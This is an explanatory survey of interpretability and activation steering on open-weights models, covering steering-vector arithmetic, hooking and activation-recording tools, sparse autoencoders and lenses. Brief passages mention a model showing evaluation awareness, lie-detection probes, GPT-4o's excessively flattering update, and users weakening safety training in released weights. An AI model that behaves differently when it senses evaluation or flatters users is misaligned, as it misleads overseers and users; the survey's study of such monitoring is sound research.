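# Interpretability of open-weights models, and whether activation steering keeps working after release

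## What a public release exposes, and how steering works

An open-weights model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Interpretability research studies what such a model computes between its input and output text. Activation steering, a technique from that research, changes this computation. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, which shifts its answers, for example toward or away from agreeing with the user. This requires access to the model's internal state, so researchers outside the developer mostly use steering on open-weights models. A steering result may not last after release, because users fine-tune and compress the model, and developers replace it with new ones.

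### What comes with the download

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they do nothing on their own. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, says a model consists of the architecture (the plan of which operations happen in which order), the parameters, and the code that runs them. A user also needs the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes.

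In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models describes six models. The one labeled "7B" has 9.0 billion parameters, counting the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 18 GB. The model has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The largest of the six takes up 758 GB, far too much for a desktop machine, so the tools for running and instrumenting large models are a separate subject.

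A downloader usually does not get an account of where the parameters came from. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI published both models' weights and tokenizer, but the card describes the training data in a few lines, as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge and filtered for some hazardous material. It does not list the documents, so nobody outside the company can check whether a given text was among them.

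Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases on 24 yes-or-no questions about disclosure of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 27 open-weights releases averaged 5.19 points, and the 14 releases with open code and data averaged 16.07. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap is built in, because access to code and data determines both a release's group and some of its points. Of the 27 open-weights releases, 23 gave the size of the training corpus, five explained how the developer acquired the data, and none gave access to the training code. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

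A few developers publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle. The release includes the token mixes used in training, the larger pools that Ai2 drew them from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone), the code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through training. By contrast, Qwen 3 32B, an open-weights model of about the same size and ability, came out without its base model, the version before training to follow instructions and reason. The K2 Team released 21.6 TB of training data and 380 checkpoints, each with a tag that users can load it by. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) describes a release of 1,707 checkpoints from five small models, the smallest with 275 million parameters, so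 that researchers with modest hardware can see when in training an ability appears.

The missing pieces matter a good deal for explaining a model, but much less for steering it. A researcher who finds an internal signal for flattery in gpt-oss cannot look up which documents produced it or watch it form during training. With Olmo 3, both are possible, at least in principle. The steering recipe below requires the weights, some prompts and a computer that can run the model, and it works the same way whether or not the training data are public.

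A company's hosted service exposes much less than a public release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what an outside examiner can do. Black-box access lets someone send inputs and study outputs. A chatbot's customers have this kind of access and see only text. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. White-box access covers the weights, the activations and the freedom to retrain. "Outside-the-box" access covers data, documentation and the developer's own findings. An open-weights release gives full white-box access and very little outside-the-box access. Customers of a hosted model can't add anything to its internal state unless the company builds a way for them to do it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe such an arrangement, in which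 examiners run whatever procedures they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. The access that an open-weights release gives also lets users weaken a model's safety training, a problem that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then converts the last list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

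An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. K2-Horizon 7B has 36 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so recording one activation per layer produces about 147,000 numbers per token. Anyone who has downloaded the model can save all of them.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of a transformer's layers that most interpretability researchers now use. It treats the activation as a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Each layer has two parts, which take turns reading the current total, computing something from it, and adding the result back in. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so the stream at "it" can pick up something from "the dog" six words earlier. The feed-forward part then works on each token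 separately.

Steering is simple because a model's layers pass information by adding lists of numbers to a shared total. An outsider can add one more list, and every later layer will process the altered total much as it would any other.

### Why researchers look for directions

The individual neuron is the obvious place to look for meaning in a network. A neuron is a single unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and it produces one number per token. K2-Horizon 7B has 12,288 neurons in each layer, or about 442,000 in total. If each neuron stood for one concept, such as legal language or Hebrew, researchers could read the model by labelling the neurons one by one.

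Often a single neuron responds to several things with no evident connection. The same neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The dominant explanation, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave in 2022, is that text contains more distinct concepts than a network has neurons, so training packs several concepts into overlapping patterns across many neurons. They called this arrangement superposition.

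Suppose three concepts share two neurons, with legal text producing the values (1, 0), Hebrew (0, 1), and DNA sequences (0.7, 0.7). A value of 0.7 on the first neuron might come from a DNA sequence or from a text that is only mildly legal. Using both neurons helps. If we multiply each value by the matching entry of the DNA pattern and add the products, a DNA sequence scores 0.98 and the other two score 0.7. This weighted sum measures how far an activation lies along a direction, here (0.7, 0.7). The measurement is still imprecise because three directions in two dimensions overlap heavily, but 4,096 dimensions can hold a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

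Not everyone accepts superposition as the cause. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in 2026 that the things a neuron responds to often only look unrelated, and that they branch from a common root. Steering doesn't require an answer to this question, but it does rely on a looser assumption that a property such as sentiment or refusal corresponds to a direction, or a small set of directions, in the activations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) presents this assumption as a hypothesis, and it is best read as one because it fits many properties well and others badly.

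### Computing and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. To find one, the researcher usually writes contrast pairs, which are matched prompts with and without the property of interest. The researcher then runs the model on them, records the activations at one layer, and compares them.

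In one common format both members of a pair share a question with two answers, marked (A) and (B). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the construction: the positive sample is the question followed by the answer that matches the behaviour, and the negative sample is the same question followed by the answer that does not. The two texts are identical up to the letter of the answer, and the researcher records the activation at that letter. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) writes the resulting vector for N pairs as

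v = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻),

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the positive and negative sample of pair i. Because averages and differences can be taken in either order, this is the same as

v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it).

The two examples in a pair differ in the target property and also in incidental wording. Averaging over several hundred pairs tends to cancel the wording differences, provided they are random. If the matching answer were always (A), the vector would contain a direction for the letter A, and adding more such pairs would not remove it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests for this problem by planting an unrelated topic in the examples and comparing the vector with the topic's own direction.

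Steering itself is one addition. At the chosen layer the activation h becomes

h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. A positive α moves the model toward the property and a negative α moves it away.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the mean activation is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) with the property and (0.1, 0.2, 0.0) without it. Subtracting gives v = (0.8, 0, 0.4). The middle entry is zero because the property made no difference there. The model is processing a new token, and its activation at that layer is h = (0.3, 0.5, 0.1). With α = 2, the researcher adds (1.6, 0, 0.8), and the activation becomes (1.9, 0.5, 0.9), which the later layers then process. With α = −1, it would have become (−0.5, 0.5, −0.3). Neither case changes any parameters, so if the researcher stops adding the vector and starts a fresh conversation, the model behaves as it did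 before steering.

Steering can also affect entries that the vector doesn't change, such as the middle one, which stayed at 0.5. Most current transformers rescale an activation before it enters a layer, dividing every entry by the activation's overall size (the square root of the mean of its squared entries). For the original h that size is about 0.34, so the layer receives 1.46 in the middle position. After steering the size is about 1.25 and the layer receives 0.40, so any information in that entry arrives at little more than a quarter of its former strength. This is one reason why a large α can make a model's answers worse overall, and why researchers have to look for a strength that is large enough to have the intended effect but small enough to keep the text coherent.

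It also means that readers can't judge the size of the push from α alone. In the example, 2v is about three times as long as h, which is a large push. Some researchers avoid this problem by scaling the vector to length 1 and setting the strength as a fraction of each token's own activation length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does. With this method, a strength of 0.5 would turn the same h into roughly (0.56, 0.5, 0.23). So a strength of 2 in one paper can't be compared with 0.5 in another without knowing what each number multiplies.

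Researchers also choose the layer by testing. They commonly compute a candidate vector at every layer, sometimes at several token positions too, and keep the one that works best. The reliability of the chosen vector varies a great deal between properties.

The method took its present form over about two years. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model using an optimisation procedure aimed at particular sentences. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the later versions, which are based on differences between activations. In 2023, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations of a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the resulting vector at one token position. Marks and Tegmark made the case for the difference of means in the same year. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged the differences over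 many pairs and added the vector at every position as the model generates. Many refinements have followed, but the plain average remains the standard starting point. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it for its own vectors on the grounds that it is simple and well supported.

### Three meanings of "still works"

Suppose a researcher publishes a vector that makes a released model more candid. Whether the vector still works a year later depends on which model someone uses it on.

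If the question is whether steering keeps working on the exact checkpoint on which the researcher tested the vector, the vector will almost certainly keep whatever effect it had, weak or strong, because a checkpoint is a file that does not change with age. The same parameters applied to the same input give the same activations, and adding the same vector at the same layer gives the same result, as long as the software and numerical precision stay the same. Results can differ slightly because different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Most models also choose each token partly at random, so one should expect to recover the average effect and not the identical sentence. A change in how the software formats a conversation before passing it to the model can matter more than either rounding or random sampling.

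Hosted models offer no such guarantee. Casper and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering, and the company restored the previous one. Customers had no say in either change, and any measurements they took of the withdrawn version describe a model they can no longer access. OpenAI cannot change or withdraw existing copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

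The question may instead concern a derivative, a fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy made from the released weights. The K2 Team, for example, published 23 quantized builds alongside its six models. These store each parameter in fewer bits, in some cases four instead of sixteen. They are easy to mistake for the originals because they have the same names and only slightly different parameters. A developer may also keep training a model after release. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement dates from November 20, 2025, and by December 12 it included a notice of Olmo 3.1, whose 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came from a longer run of the same reinforcement learning. Since a derivative starts from the original's parameters, there is some reason to hope that a direction found in the original survives in it. How much survives has to be measured, and presumably depends on how far the later training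 or compression moved the parameters.

Or they mean a different model altogether, either one from another developer or a successor trained anew. The old model's file is irrelevant to this case. Often the vector can't even be added because its size is wrong. For example, activations in K2-Horizon 32B have 5,120 entries, so a vector of 4,096 entries can't be added to them. Even when the sizes match, the vector may not work. The K2 Team copied the depth and width of its 7B model from Qwen3-8B, an earlier model by a different developer, so a vector from Qwen3-8B could be added to K2-Horizon 7B without any error message. But the two models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect entry 1,000 of an activation to mean the same thing in both.

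With a new model, saying that steering "still works" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the old vector or to the method that produced it. A researcher can reuse the old vector, with or without translating it into the new model's coordinates, or run the contrast pairs through the new model to compute a fresh vector, which is called re-extraction. If the fresh vector works, the method still works, but the old vector may be useless.

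## How researchers record and alter the internals of a released model

Researchers record a model's activations to compute a steering vector and change them to apply it. Both steps require code that acts after the model receives its input and before it selects a token. On a small model, this takes a few lines of Python. The largest releases need many processors and software built to generate text as fast as possible, and that software causes most of the difficulty.

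### Hooks

Researchers usually start with Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face that downloads a model's files and builds the model in memory. The model consists of nested parts that PyTorch, the underlying framework, calls modules. Each layer is a module, and so are the attention and feed-forward parts inside it. PyTorch lets users attach a function, known as a hook, to any module and calls it every time the module runs. The hook can copy the numbers going into or coming out of the module, change them, or do both.

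*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example with Llama-3.1-8B. A hook on the feed-forward part of one layer sets three neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The script attaches the hook, runs the prompt, reads off the most likely next token and removes the hook. If the hook were left in place, it would alter every later run too. To steer the model instead, a researcher would attach the hook to the whole layer and add a scaled steering vector, αv, to its output.

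Recording works the same way, except that the hook copies the output without changing it. The introductory example for nnsight, a library by the same group, runs ten tokens about the Eiffel Tower through GPT-2 and returns a 1 × 10 × 768 array, which holds 768 numbers for each of the ten tokens in one prompt. Matching activations to tokens is easy here because the rows are in token order, so the fourth row holds the fourth token's activations.

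### What fast serving software changes

Transformers is convenient but slow. Services with many users run models on inference engines, such as the leading open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, which keep the GPUs (the processors that do nearly all of a model's arithmetic) as busy as possible. Researchers want this speed too. The experiments in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used hooks on vLLM and took tens of minutes, while slower research libraries would have taken several hours.

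The engines gain speed by reorganizing computation, which breaks assumptions that a simple hook relies on. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how vLLM forms a new batch at every step and stacks the tokens of all current requests in one long list. A hook that adds αv to the whole list therefore steers every request in the batch. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a vLLM hook that saves the last row of the list as the activation of the prompt's last token. This is correct for a single prompt, but when several prompts share the batch, the last row belongs to only one of them.

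Inference engines also split long prompts into chunks. With a chunk size of 4,096 tokens, the activations for a 10,000-token document arrive in three passes, and the 100th token of the third chunk is the 8,292nd token of the document. Researchers who don't account for this will match activations to the wrong tokens without getting an error.

Large models need several GPUs, and inference engines often split each layer's arithmetic among them, which is called tensor parallelism. Partway through a layer, each GPU holds only a partial result, so a hook there records a fragment. After the GPUs merge their results, each holds the full activation, so a hook records the same activation once per GPU.

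Another shortcut is the CUDA graph. The engine records the sequence of operations a GPU performs in one pass, then replays it without going back to the Python code. Ordinary hooks are Python code, so they don't run during a replay. The simplest fix is to turn off CUDA graphs, but this slows down the whole engine.

Some problems are easy to miss because the model still produces fluent text. An inference engine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new one. If it discards and recomputes those results, the recomputation leaves out the steering. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* had to watch for this. Another problem is that the vLLM engine splits the residual stream into two arrays, the hidden state and the residual, so the code for *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, edits their sum.

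Blum and colleagues measured how much generation slows without the engine's optimizations. Compared with unsteered vLLM, steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the average time between tokens by 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens, another research library. The increase was 1.2% with OrigaMI, which builds the edit into the CUDA graph. OrigaMI is their own system, but EasySteer, a tool from other developers that can also add a simple vector inside the graph, did about as well. Adding one vector takes very little arithmetic, so steering should barely slow generation if the software is designed for it.

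### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released vLLM-Lens, a plugin for vLLM, in April 2026. It lets a researcher attach instructions to an individual request. For steering, the researcher supplies the vector, the layers, the strength and, if needed, the token positions. The plugin sets up the hooks and sends the vector to every GPU involved.

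Suppose three requests of 5, 3 and 4 tokens share a batch, and only the second uses steering. vLLM stores the boundaries between requests (0, 5, 8 and 12) and a list that identifies each request. vLLM-Lens uses both to find the second request's rows, 6 to 8, and adds αv only to those rows. A steered answer, an unsteered control and a probe can therefore run in the same batch.

Under tensor parallelism, every GPU must make the edit, because each computes part of the next layer from the altered activation. Recording needs only one GPU, since all of them hold the same residual stream after merging their partial results. The plugin moves the recorded activations to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the model's answer.

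The developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on a single GPU. Each tool ran Facebook's OPT-30B to generate 1,000 answers to prompts from the Alpaca dataset and recorded one layer's activations for all tokens. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. By that measure, plain vLLM is about ten times faster than Transformers, so vLLM-Lens's speedup over Transformers comes mostly from vLLM itself.

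These figures have several limitations, most of which the developers acknowledge. They had optimised vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the comparison. They ran the libraries on default settings, apart from adjusting batch sizes, and did not test nnsight's remote service. The nnsight figure applies to version 0.6.3. In a provisional test of a forthcoming version, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. By late November 2026 nnsight had reached version 0.8.4, so the 10.6 figure is not a reliable guide to the current difference. The benchmark measured only recording, which sends much more data off the GPU than steering does. The developers expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in audits that apply different operations to different requests, which the benchmark did not include.

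The plugin's developers built it partly because other tools could not handle the largest models. Some behaviours seem to need that scale. Read and colleagues reported in 2026 that Kimi K2.5 showed evaluation awareness and smaller models did not. The next test applied three lie-detection probes to 371 role-playing samples, on machines with four H100 GPUs each.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
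|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Waiting time hardly grows with model size, but larger models need more hardware. Gemma used about 4 GPU-minutes and Kimi K2.5 about 71. This test has no figure for a competing tool, because nnsight ran out of memory when the developers tried it across several machines.

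### Three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

Computing a steering vector takes a few hundred prompts, but training a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, takes far more data. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weights model with a trillion parameters, for 3 billion tokens.

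Goodfire modified SGLang and took two steps to make recording activations easier. First, it prepared all the text beforehand, so the model didn't have to generate any. Processing existing text is much faster per token because an engine can process a whole prompt at once but must generate an answer one token at a time. Goodfire could also do without CUDA graphs, which mainly help with generation. Second, it recorded activations after the eight GPUs had merged their results for the layer, so it never had to assemble an activation from fragments.

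The remaining problem was moving the data off the GPUs without pausing the model. The modified engine first copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is quick, and records in a queue where the copy is and which tokens it came from. While the model keeps running, a separate process follows the queue and moves the copies to the computer's main memory, and another compresses them and writes them to disk. This last process also undoes the engine's rearrangements by separating each batch into its original documents and labeling every piece with its document, chunk and position.

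The pipeline processed 14,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours, or 476 GPU-hours. Ten such machines, with 80 GPUs in total, would take about 6 hours, which is how Goodfire could finish overnight. Goodfire says the job would take over a year at a naive rate of 100 tokens per second. This is slightly exaggerated, because it would take 347 days.

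The compressed activations for 3 billion tokens filled about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token. That is enough space for 5,500 two-byte numbers, and the uncompressed activations must have been larger. An activation from K2-Horizon 7B has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes, so 3 billion of them would fill 24.6 TB before compression. At 33 TB per layer, thirty layers of Kimi K2 Thinking would fill about a petabyte, which explains why Goodfire chose a single layer.

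Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the data and used the autoencoder's directions to steer the model's written reasoning as the model generated it. The steering ran on the same modified engine, but Goodfire doesn't describe the implementation. The demonstration shows that steering is technically possible on a trillion-parameter release, but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

### Choosing a tool

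nnsight is the most flexible of the common tools. A user writes ordinary Python inside a marked block, as if every internal value were already available, and the library carries out those lines at the right points of the run. It works with any PyTorch model. It can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal number changed slightly. vLLM-Lens can't do this as it comes, and it only reads and edits the residual stream. Its developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens to people who need more, or adding the missing hooks to the source code.

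TransformerLens returns a model's output and its activations from a single command. Until version 3.0, the maintainers had to fit every new architecture into the library's single transformer implementation, which they describe as TransformerLens's biggest source of trouble. The new version supports more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. By default it keeps the original weights, so its activations match those from Hugging Face's software. A vector computed in one program should therefore work in the other without conversion.

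IBM's vLLM-Hook is aimed at companies that already run a model on vLLM. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) divide the tool's functions into passive programming, which saves internal values without changing the answer, and active programming, which changes those values. A configuration file names the model, the layers and, for steering, the vector and its strength, so one team can pass a working setup to another. Users have to work out beforehand which parts of the model matter. Ko and colleagues place that analysis outside the project's scope, although IBM Think's article *A new way of debugging open-weight models* presents the tool as finding exactly which connections cause an error.

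Published tests of vLLM-Hook's speed measured different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, ran a steering demonstration in about 2.7 seconds on vLLM-Hook and apparently 25.1 seconds on Hugging Face's software. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, found the tool unusable even at one request per second, because users waited 10 to 15 times longer for the first token. They were recording the activations of every layer, and the plugin paused the model while copying each one to main memory, whereas a steering vector stays on the GPU. Yu and colleagues also tested an early version. Ko and colleagues have since rewritten the plugin to keep CUDA graphs by default, so the result may no longer hold.

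### Who can study the largest releases

Researchers first need enough GPU memory to hold the model. K2-Horizon 7B has 18 GB of parameters, which fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) recorded and steered models of up to 70 billion parameters on one machine with four 48 GB workstation cards, which is within reach of many university groups. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, so researchers have to spread the model and their code over several machines.

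In practice, the people who can instrument a trillion-parameter model are companies like Goodfire, government institutes, and academics with time on a large cluster. The main expense is having eight or sixteen data-centre GPUs with the model loaded. After that, a steering experiment takes little time or storage. For example, 500 contrast pairs with 100 tokens in each prompt contain 100,000 tokens, which Goodfire's pipeline would process in about seven seconds. Saving one activation from each of the 1,000 prompts would take around 11 MB in total.

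Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found signs of this obstacle. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, although much better open-weights models existed. The survey dates from 2024, before most of the tools above, and researchers may have used weaker models partly out of habit.

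The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share a loaded model. Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains. A researcher writes an experiment in nnsight and adds the setting `remote=True`. nnsight then sends the instructions to NDIF, which runs them on a shared copy of the model, so the researcher's own computer never loads the weights. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

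Access is free with a registered key, and NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models as available. The largest model named in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, which is much smaller than Kimi K2.5. NDIF also offers to load other models and training checkpoints on request. Anybody can download these models, so a vector computed on NDIF stays usable even if the service stops hosting the model it was made for. Remote access works well for steering, which requires downloading only a few megabytes, but much less well for collections like Goodfire's, since 33 TB would take about three days to download at one gigabit per second.

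## Reading activations with feature dictionaries, lenses and text decoders

A saved activation from K2-Horizon 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone what text the model was processing. Researchers have three main ways to make it readable. A sparse autoencoder splits the activation into labelled parts, a lens converts it into a ranking of likely words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs of English about it.

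### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers call each direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary a feature. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder adds up the features in proportion to their strengths. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps for an activation x as

a = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec,

where a is the list of strengths, σ is a function that typically sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of W_dec is one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

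loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths times a constant λ, and it penalizes using many features at once.

The earlier example of three concepts sharing two neurons shows what the penalty does. Legal text was at (1, 0), Hebrew at (0, 1) and DNA sequences at (0.7, 0.7). The activation (1.4, 1.4) could be 1.4 of legal text plus 1.4 of Hebrew, or 2 of DNA. Both sums are exact, but the strengths add up to 2.8 for legal text plus Hebrew and only 2 for DNA, so the penalty is lower for DNA. If the text was a Hebrew contract, the autoencoder would wrongly identify it as DNA. The method relies on most concepts being absent from most text.

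Many autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty, so researchers can directly control how many features they have to read. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 192 of 26,624 features for Qwen3-4B.

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, a person or a language model looks at the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Another model can then test the label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Researchers can also use the logit lens, described below, to see which words the feature's direction makes more likely. A label based on the strongest passages may not fit the many passages where the feature is weakly active.

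### Which models have public dictionaries

Anyone with enough computing power can train a dictionary for an open-weights model, but for many popular models somebody has already done it. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for browsing features, listed these among others in late November 2026:

| Models | Dictionary | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind |
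| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 SAEs | David Chanin |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | OpenMOSS, Fudan University |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE | Goodfire |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Qwen Scope | Alibaba |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss BatchTopK SAEs | Andy Arditi |
| Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B SAE | David Chanin |
| Olmo 3 32B | Olmo 3 32B SAE | Bartosz Cywinski |

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes feature dictionaries for every layer of seven models. For Qwen3-8B, each layer's dictionary has about 65,000 features, with 50 or 100 active per token. Each dictionary has about 537 million parameters, so a set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model.

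Six of the seven are base models, while most people use the instruction-trained versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the instruction-trained versions of three Qwen3 models. Its autoencoders are trained on public text, so others can repeat the training, and they cover the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers as well as the residual stream.

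Llama 3.3 70B appears to be the largest model with a dictionary on Neuronpedia's list. The list has no entry for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5, the four largest models in the vLLM-Lens test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is among the site's models, but none of the listed dictionaries has its name. Dictionaries for these models may exist elsewhere, since the list also omits Goodfire's dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking. But someone who downloads one of the largest releases will probably have to train their own.

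### What the dictionaries miss

Feature dictionaries never reconstruct activations exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features, 38 of them active on average, left 22.6% of the variation in Gemma-2-2B's layer-6 activations unexplained. One with about 64,000 features and 118 active left 12.1%. Adding features reduces the error but gives people more to read. The unexplained part has no labels, so a search through the features cannot find what it contains.

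The model's predictions suffer less than these percentages suggest. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how well Qwen3-8B predicts text when a reconstruction replaces the real activation. A dictionary of about 64,000 features scored 98.9%. This score is usually defined so that 0% is the model's performance with the activation deleted. Deleting a whole layer's activation wrecks a model, so 98.9% is less impressive than it sounds.

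A dictionary trained on a hundredth of the data scored 98.4%, and its labels predicted activity almost as well (0.852 against 0.866). But similar scores do not guarantee similar features, a point *Diminishing Returns* makes in its subtitle. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported their finding in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. This makes it risky to treat a feature from one dictionary as a natural unit of the model. The differences matter less to researchers who use a dictionary to get ideas and then check them by other means. One dictionary may have a single feature for dogs while another has one for each breed, and both can be useful.

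Dictionaries have also done poorly against probes, small classifiers trained on activations to detect one property. If features isolate the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on features should do well, especially with few training examples. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that classifiers built on features did better on some datasets, but that adding them to ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

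Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained dictionaries with versions in which either the feature directions or the pattern of active features was random. In sparse probing, which builds a classifier from a few features, the partly random versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. They conclude that current tests cannot establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. This does not mean that dictionaries learn nothing, because the partly random versions could still adjust whatever part was not fixed.

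The best argument for feature dictionaries is that, unlike probes, they don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it. A trained dictionary also takes little enough compute to run on every token. For a known property such as refusal, though, a probe is the better first choice.

### Lenses

A lens expresses an activation in the model's own vocabulary. At the end of a normal run, a transformer rescales its last activation and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, called the unembedding, which gives every token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operations to an activation h from an earlier layer:

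p = softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

For K2-Horizon 7B, this gives 250,624 probabilities, and people usually look at the top few. At the last layer, these probabilities are exactly the model's prediction. Earlier layers may encode information differently, and their top words are often meaningless.

In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer. It replaces h with Th + b, where training chooses the matrix T and the offset b so that the lens's probabilities Q match the model's final probabilities P. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

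D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v)),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree. Nobody has to label any examples, because the model's own output is the target.

The matrix T has as many rows and columns as the activation has entries. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 entries, so each lens needs 67 million parameters. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced this cost with a system called OmniLens. It restricts the correction to

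T = I + c·B·A,

where I leaves the activation unchanged, A condenses it to 64 numbers, B expands those back to 8,192, and c is a fixed scale. A lens then needs about 1.06 million parameters. OmniLens has 482 lenses for this model, six in each of its 80 layers and two more. Full-size versions would have had 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model, and the reduced ones have half a billion.

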